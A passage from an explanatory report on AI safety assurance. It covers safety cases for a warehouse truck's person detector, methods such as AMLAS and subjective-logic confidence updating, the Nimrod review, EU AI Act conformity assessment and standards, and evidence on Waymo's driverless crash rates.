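| Claim 1 | The truck meets no more than 0.02 people an hour | Logs from a warehouse with gates |
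| Claim 2 | The network misses no more than 1 in 10,000 of them | 29,956 staged encounters without a miss |
| Claim 3 | The scanner fails no more than 1 time in 100 | 299 trials without a failure |
| Claim 4 | No more than 1 in 10 people whom both devices miss suffers an injury | Engineers' estimate |
| Assumption | No more than 1 in 10 of the network's misses also defeats the scanner | None |

Claim 3 and the assumption together mean that the scanner fails in 0.109 of the network's misses. The risk is therefore

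0.02 × 1/10,000 × 0.109 × 1/10 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour

This is about a fifth of what the criterion allows. A full safety case would also need branches for the other hazards, such as a load that slides off when the truck brakes hard, and a claim about the overall residual risk.

### How a reviewer would attack it

The assumption about shared failures is the weakest step. The two tests don't support it, because the engineers tested the network and the scanner separately. Claim 4 is also weak, but the engineers could at least observe how people react to an approaching truck.

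A reviewer might first work out how wrong the assumption could be without the top claim failing. The gates alone reduce the risk to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the scanner only has to halve it. With the figures in the table, the truck would meet its criterion if up to 49% of the network's misses also defeated the scanner. But if the miss rate and the share of misses that injure somebody were both twice as high, as at the pessimistic end of the first estimate, the limit would be about 12%, barely above the assumed 10%.

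The reviewer could then look for a counterexample by staging scenes in which a mechanic kneels beside a broken-down truck, partly hidden by pallets. Suppose the reviewer continues until the network has missed 20 people, and the scanner also fails in 8 of those cases. A failure share of 40% would give a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets the criterion. But with only 20 cases, the true share could be as high as 61% at 95% confidence. The risk would then be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high.

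The provider may be right if it objects that the reviewer chose unusually difficult scenes, but it would have to show how common such scenes are among the network's misses, and it has no data on this. To repair the safety case, the provider could replace the assumption with evidence, either by checking how the scanner responds to the network's misses in ordinary operation or by mounting the scanner where pallets don't block its view and repeating the reviewer's test.

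### Counter-arguments inside the safety case

*Assurance 2.0*, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes such attacks part of the safety case. Whoever writes the case records *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and must refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. "Pallets can hide a person from both the camera and the scanner" would be a defeater for the assumption about the truck. The method also uses *side claims* to state why a step in the argument is justified.

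*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars in which a single AI system turns camera images into steering. The paper replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that these requirements are complete and correct. The safety case then depends almost entirely on the side claim, which is very hard to support for a learned component because its specification is never complete.

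To avoid gaps, Chen and colleagues divide the work into 15 stages, from collecting requirements to maintaining vehicles on the road. At each stage they consider people, machines, materials, methods, measurements and the environment, which gives 90 headings. The headings would prompt a team to ask who labelled the images and with what tools. But they describe the development process, so a team could fill in all 90 and still miss a hazard such as a crouching worker in a dark coat.

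### AMLAS: the argument for a learned component

Claim 2 in the truck's safety case needs more support than one test result. A reviewer will also ask whether the training images resemble the warehouse and whether the developers had already seen the test data. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for answering such questions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using the example of a stop sign detector.

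1. *Scoping.* Engineers work out what the component has to contribute to the safety of the whole system. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. *Requirements.* The engineers translate this into measures that developers can use. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
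3. *Data.* The images must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example they come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that don't exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because the collection contains too little heavy rain.
4. *Learning.* The developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one with the help of internal test data.
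5. *Verification.* Testing independent of the developers uses data that they haven't seen. It deliberately includes many difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.
6. *Deployment.* The engineers integrate the model into the vehicle and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage of the process comes with a GSN pattern, a partly completed argument with gaps for the details of the product. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses the process to build a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake, and reports that it produces 34 items of evidence.

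The translation in the second stage can easily go wrong. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. A detector that finds only 92% of signs but raises hardly any false alarms can score above 0.90 and still miss the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect engineers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. The third stage can also become very large, because the six features in the example have 1,728 combinations and the data should include every one that can realistically occur.

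AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that the method takes the system's safety requirements and acceptable risk as inputs. If those are wrong, even a perfect AMLAS argument will support the wrong claim. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

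Hawkins and colleagues note that conventional safeguards may reduce how much the engineers have to prove about the learned component. With the gates and the scanner, the truck would meet its criterion even if the network missed 1 person in 2,200. Engineers could show that the network's miss rate is no higher than that with about 6,500 encounters without a miss, instead of 29,956. But allowing that miss rate would use up the whole safety margin, and the calculation relies on the unsupported assumption about shared failures.

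### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and prescribes the topics it must cover, including risk analysis, data integrity, testing and the product's whole life cycle. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or criteria for passing, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Under the standard, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on objective data, according to Herd and Heinemann's *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The truck's safety case wouldn't yet meet that test, because it depends on an assumption without evidence and on an estimate by its own engineers.

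UL 4600 also introduced *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements, each with a threshold, that the provider attaches to particular claims. For example, if the truck's logs showed 0.05 encounters an hour instead of 0.02, claim 1 would be false and the provider would have to revise the argument.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the AI in a road vehicle doesn't create unreasonable risk. It offers principles for building an argument specific to each project, because giving detailed process or product requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk was considered impossible, according to a passage quoted in slides by Critical Systems Labs, a company that develops tools for safety cases. A single metric or final test report isn't enough, according to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*. The provider also needs evidence about requirements,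 architecture, datasets, runtime safeguards and monitoring. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object detector.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer may accept each step of the truck's safety case with some doubt and want to know how much doubt this leaves about the top claim. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the first three claims, 80% sure of claim 4 and 60% sure of the assumption. If the top claim needs all five and the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence in it is

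0.95³ × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 41%

Removing all doubt about the first three claims would raise this figure only to 48%, while raising confidence in the assumption to 95% would raise it to 65%. A calculation like this can show where new evidence would help most, even though its inputs are personal judgements.

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares three more elaborate methods. The first uses a Bayesian network, which passes probabilities up through the argument much as in the example but lets the user give each claim a different weight. The second uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which the user gives a verdict on each item of evidence and separately states how firm that verdict is. The third is Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, which lets users express belief in words such as "low" or "certain".

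| Method | Decisions in an average case | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 hours |

The estimates are for an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average of six published safety cases. In the worst case, where users can't rely on default settings, they would have to make more than 10,000 decisions with Certus and fewer than 1,000 with the Bayesian network.

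The times depend heavily on a guess. Diemert and Weber assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and every other decision 30 seconds, values they say they chose by intuition. The argument has 132 items of evidence, so judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Dempster-Shafer takes about twice as long, mainly because it needs two judgements for each item. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer Certus to a Bayesian network. It also doesn't test whether any of the methods gives accurate results, which matters more than an hour's difference in effort.

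Confidence should also change once a product is in use. Herd and Heinemann update it automatically for a network that detects traffic cones, using *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it, the three values are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

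In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because the test data may not be representative. During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time and records a violation for each image in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief. If one of the ten has a violation, belief falls to 0.75 and disbelief rises to 0.08.

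The method combines each new opinion with the old one, so confidence rises slowly as long as nothing goes wrong. A violation triggers an extra penalty that immediately shifts some belief to disbelief. This makes the method a better alarm than ordinary Bayesian updating, which would hardly react to one bad group of images after thousands of good observations. But because of the penalty, the result is no longer an ordinary probability that engineers could compare with a failure rate.

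Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method only in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A real vehicle has no record of the cones it missed. The truck's provider could use its log of scanner stops instead, but this would raise confidence in the network without testing the assumption about shared failures, because the log leaves out anyone both devices missed.

### Looking only for support

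People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and *confirmation bias* makes them more likely to notice evidence in its favour. Their method can make this bias worse. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that combines vision, language and action. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or reverse, so the car has to check whether the instruction is safe.

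Yu and colleagues extended the car industry's usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. They wrote one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but couldn't complete a trip. The patterns distinguish situations such as intersections, lane changes and reversing, because an instruction that is harmless in one situation can be deadly in another.

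Their procedure starts with a top claim that the system is sufficiently safe and divides it into smaller claims. For each of the smallest claims, the analyst searches the system's documentation for suitable evidence. The procedure has no step for finding evidence against the claim. The context also limits the argument to a driving simulator, so it couldn't support a claim about public roads even if every step were sound. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that general-purpose models raise further difficulties, since developers discover many of their capabilities only after training.

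### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

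The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

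Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases, and many of the same complaints had come up in an earlier inquiry into a British rail accident. Safety cases were too long, outside consultants wrote them, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. Haddon-Cave is also wary of GSN because its diagrams start from the conclusion that the system is safe and some were yards long, which can give readers false comfort.

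The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to the risks that need managing. They should be short and easy to understand, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment should have a major role in writing them. Their involvement would help with the truck too, because a mechanic would probably know that people kneel beside broken-down trucks, which a consultant who had never visited the warehouse might not realize.

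Independent review is the usual protection against bias, but it did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod's safety case. The inquiry found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, shared responsibility for the failure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may be an employee of the company. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, encourages companies to use an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

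An independent reviewer therefore needs to do more than check that the documents are complete. SCSC recommends a *dialectic* review, in which people test the argument by arguing against it. The truck's reviewer would need the raw test data, access to a working truck and enough time to stage difficult scenes. The provider could also test the review by planting a few errors in a copy of the safety case, such as results from an older network, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

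There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. The Haddon-Cave review calls them "invaluable" but gives no accident figures to support this. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. That is an informed judgement about a single accident, and the same accident shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance. The effect would be hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that introduces safety cases may change other practices at the same time.

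A more modest argument for safety cases is that they help other people find mistakes. The truck's provider could have multiplied the network's miss rate by the scanner's failure rate in a spreadsheet without noticing that this assumes the two fail independently. In a safety case, that assumption has its own symbol with no evidence beneath it, so a reviewer can ask why it is unsupported.

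## Who checks compliance, and what does a pass mean?

A public official, a paid outsider or a colleague of the authors may look for flaws in a product's safety case, or nobody may, depending on which law covers the product. European law requires a check before a provider sells a high-risk AI system, but the provider can do this check alone for most of the uses that the AI Act lists. Two systems with the same mark of approval may therefore have received very different scrutiny.

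A *test* measures how a system behaves, for example by counting how often the truck's network misses a person in 29,956 staged encounters. An *audit* compares what an organisation does with what its own rules or a standard require. For example, an auditor might pick ten changes to the network and check whether somebody reviewed each one. *Certification* is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure for establishing whether a product meets the legal requirements. It can draw on tests, audits and certificates, and it doesn't always involve an outsider.

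A buyer needs to know which of these checks took place and what each one covered. Even if the truck's maker has a certificate for its quality management and a good test report on the scanner, a stack of pallets could still hide a mechanic from both the scanner and the camera.

### The provider's own check

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and a product law listed in Annex I requires an outside check of that product.

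For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows a procedure called *internal control*. The provider of the hiring program would take these steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the program meets the requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
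3. It checks that the way it developed the program, and its plan for monitoring the program after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, registers the program in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years.

No outsider sees the full documentation unless an authority asks for it. The CE marking on such a product means that the provider has declared it compliant.

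The provider also makes the first decision on whether its system is high-risk. It can conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider then has to document its reasons and register the system. This exception doesn't apply to a hiring program that profiles applicants.

The Act's requirements are too general to check directly, so a provider could use Buscemi and colleagues' controls and tests, or the questions from the 2026 recruitment study. The choice matters because a provider with tidy records can pass the questions and controls even if its hiring program discriminates, while a test of the error rates in each ethnic group can reveal the discrimination.

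### Notified bodies and product laws

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or recognise emotions, may need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. A provider can choose to assess its own system instead only if it has fully applied official standards covering the Act's requirements. No such standards exist yet, so every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body.

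The notified body assesses the provider's quality management and then the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, and demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it runs its own, and as a last resort it can get access to the trained model. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, during which the body audits the provider periodically. This assessment is much more demanding than internal control, but the body doesn't have to test the system itself if it finds the documents convincing.

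For medical devices, toys, lifts and several other products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. Under the medical device rules, a notified body generally has to assess software that informs a diagnosis, so the maker of the program that sorts chest scans would go to one.

Some product laws let manufacturers that follow the relevant standards check their own products. The maker of a toy with a high-risk AI system can do this only if it also follows official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

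The warehouse truck is a machine, so the EU's Machinery Regulation governs its assessment. That regulation requires an outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. If it doesn't, the truck may need no outside assessment, and the AI in it wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act either.

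| System | Who checks it before sale | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
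| Machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | 2 August 2028 at the latest, through changes to that regulation |

### What following a standard proves

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. A provider can use other methods but must show that they meet the law. The Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that a standard has no such legal effect before it is cited.

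EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied since 14 October, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Its effect is fairly narrow, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything". The standard covers how a provider organises governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, mainly to meet Article 17.

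If the provider of the hiring program follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has adequate procedures for testing the program and handling complaints, but not that the program treats applicants fairly or that its residual risk is acceptable under Article 9(5). Following the standard also doesn't give the toy maker the option to check its own toy, because that option depends on a different set of requirements.

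An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to show compliance with Article 17 of the Act. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for that article because it differs fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and in the aim of its management system.

Before the Commission can assess and cite the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC have to deal with the comments, approve the final text and publish it. The Slovenian edition of the draft of EN 18286 is dated January 2026, about nine months before that standard's citation. If prEN 18228 moved at the same pace from the start of the German comment period in September, the Commission would cite it around June 2027, about five months before the duties of providers of hiring programs start. This estimate is weak because it rests on one earlier standard, and prEN 18228 covers more contentious questions.

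prEN 18228 could have difficulty passing the Commission's review. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to contain reproducible tests and to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its requirements should also concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. But prEN 18228 lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and requires them to have competent staff. CEN-CENELEC can reply that Article 9 doesn't set a level of risk either. EN 18286 is almost entirely about the company and still passed the review, presumably because Article 17 is also about the company.

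In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope, and how they fit together. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

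It also changed the definition of a *safety component*. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't qualify. But AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

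This exception broadens the definition. The truck's person detector is plainly a safety component, and software that only chooses the order of deliveries probably isn't. Software that sets the truck's speed to save battery power has no safety purpose, but it would probably count because its failure could injure somebody. It is less clear whether the definition covers software that works exactly as built but still chooses a dangerous speed. The text refers to "failure or malfunctioning", and engineers and lawyers could disagree about whether this is either.

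The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Article 9 of the Act will therefore affect the truck only indirectly. Until separate AI standards for machinery exist, standards cited under the AI Act can also give machine makers a presumption of conformity.

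The amendment also lets some notified bodies assess AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act. They must already work under laws such as the one on medical devices, and an authority must already have checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this interim power as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the duties for products begin, but the article sets only the application deadline. Product makers that wait until mid-2028 may therefore depend on how quickly authorities process the applications.

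Designations will also be more specific. The body that assesses the chest scan program would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images, so a body that knows only medical devices shouldn't qualify.

### Was the delay justified?

According to the amendment's recitals, the delay was justified because the lack of standards and national authorities would have raised costs considerably. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN-CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By the original start date, 2 August 2026, the Commission hadn't cited any standards. Providers would have had to guess what authorities would accept, and small companies are the least able to absorb the cost of a wrong guess.

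The main argument against the delay is that the duties don't depend on the standards. A provider can look for hazards, set thresholds and measure error rates without prEN 18228, whose method comes largely from a medical device standard that manufacturers have used for years. During the delay, people still face systems that nobody has been required to assess. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

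The delay also has a lasting effect because of a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

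The case for delay is strongest for outside assessments, which need designated bodies and agreed criteria, and weaker for the provider's own check. Legislators could have started the basic duties on risk management and record-keeping earlier and given providers more time for the rest. They could also have limited the grace period for everyone, which would have removed much of the incentive to sell a system just before the deadline.

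### How vehicle regulators do it

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. No authority approves a model before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them against the federal safety standards. If a car fails, or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall it and provide a free remedy. The defect rule is especially important for driverless cars, because most federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags.

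The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems requires approval before sale. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses its safety case and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June.

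The AI Act's internal control resembles the American system, but the American standards specify both a test and a passing result, so NHTSA can repeat the test and show that a manufacturer was wrong. An authority could also retest the hiring program, but the provider itself chose the 2% limit on wrongful rejections. If it had chosen 5%, the same results might have passed.

### Self-assessment and paid assessors

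Critics of self-assessment point out that the provider benefits from a pass. The usual reply is that authorities can demand the documents, take a system off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Outside assessors are also scarce, so sending every hiring program to one would create long queues.

This reply is more convincing when the harm is visible. If the truck crushes somebody's foot, there will probably be an investigation. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the program made a mistake, or whether it makes the same mistake more often with people of the applicant's ethnic group. Yet the Act relies on the provider's own check for hiring, among other uses. Authorities could compensate by testing a random sample of programs each year, much as NHTSA does with cars.

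An outside assessor has a different conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and a strict body may lose customers. A notified body can also meet its obligations and still miss a problem. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a notified body was certifying PIP's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

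The law requires notified bodies to be independent, authorities can withdraw their designation, and newer rules require unannounced audits of medical device makers. These rules make outright negligence riskier, but they don't remove the incentive to be lenient in doubtful cases. An authority could reduce that incentive by assigning assessors at random from a list. The 2026 amendment makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that the EU's AI Office supervises and that need an outside check, which avoids the problem for those systems. They include some whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

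### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Critics object that people have to pay to read harmonised standards even though the standards have legal effects. In a 2024 case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286. It refuses to disclose drafts and working papers, arguing that they have no legal effect yet and that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Anybody can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, as the Commission points out, but the committee has made most of its choices by then.

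Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominate the committee writing the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and the names of consultants' clients. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

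The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That figure is hard to interpret because an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, and the complainant wanted such ties disclosed.

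There is better evidence that other groups have some influence. An association representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228 and EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. Such groups still report difficulty with the cost and length of the process.

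The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that the 2024 ruling hadn't settled whether the public should also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the process and reviews the standards before approving them, but it suggested ways to get the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicized these suggestions in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

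Publishing minutes could make some experts more cautious in meetings, but publishing their affiliations would have few drawbacks and would let outsiders check the claim that industry is in the minority. This matters especially for prEN 18228, because its drafters chose to let providers decide how much risk is acceptable, and readers have good reason to ask how many of those drafters work for providers.

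## Do assessed systems cause less harm in practice?

A product that passes an assessment can have a good safety record for other reasons. A careful, well-funded company will probably build a safer product and also write a better safety case, and the product might have been just as safe without one. The most detailed safety records come from driverless cars, because American operators have to report their crashes, which can be compared with those of human drivers on the same streets.

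### Driverless cars and human drivers

The most independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. It covers driverless taxis run by Waymo in four cities up to the end of 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

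That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but the difference varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human one in San Francisco, but 71% below it in Los Angeles and 76% below it in Phoenix. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher.

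Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, and estimates that average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

| Comparison | Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate | 95% interval |
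|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Crashes that people would report to the police | Police-reported crashes in the same cities | 68% lower | 60% to 76% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | Surface streets in the same areas, corrected for unreported crashes | 82% lower | 79% to 85% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a death or serious injury | Surface streets in the same areas, uncorrected | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |

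Even this distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths alone, as Kalra and Paddock's calculations suggest.

### Matching the roads and counting the crashes

The choice of benchmark matters because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

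Neither comparison shows how safe Waymo's driverless cars are on freeways, because Waymo's benchmark leaves freeways out and the cars didn't use them during the IIHS study. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police and raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities.

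Empty cars have the opposite effect, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with passengers and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. If Waymo's injury rate were increased by the ratio of 44 to 28, and the correction for unreported crashes were also left out, the reduction would still be about 59%. This is only a rough check, since trips with passengers may differ in route and speed, but it suggests these two problems can't explain the whole difference.

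Newer vehicles don't seem to explain why Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers, and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

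A more awkward problem is that independent researchers still depend on the companies' data. Waymo supplied the mileage for the IIHS study, and operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to infer from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched this in only 7 of them. The descriptions may therefore favour the operator, although people reading them might make fewer mistakes than the model did. Reports of injuries and airbag deployments depend less on the wording, because operators enter them in separate fields.

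The results also apply only to Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Waymo's former competitor Cruise and 10 by Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate their crash rates because neither company published its driverless mileage. A company with a poor safety record has little reason to publish its mileage.

### What the crash rates leave out

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The warehouse truck poses the same kind of hazard when its controller releases the brake too soon.

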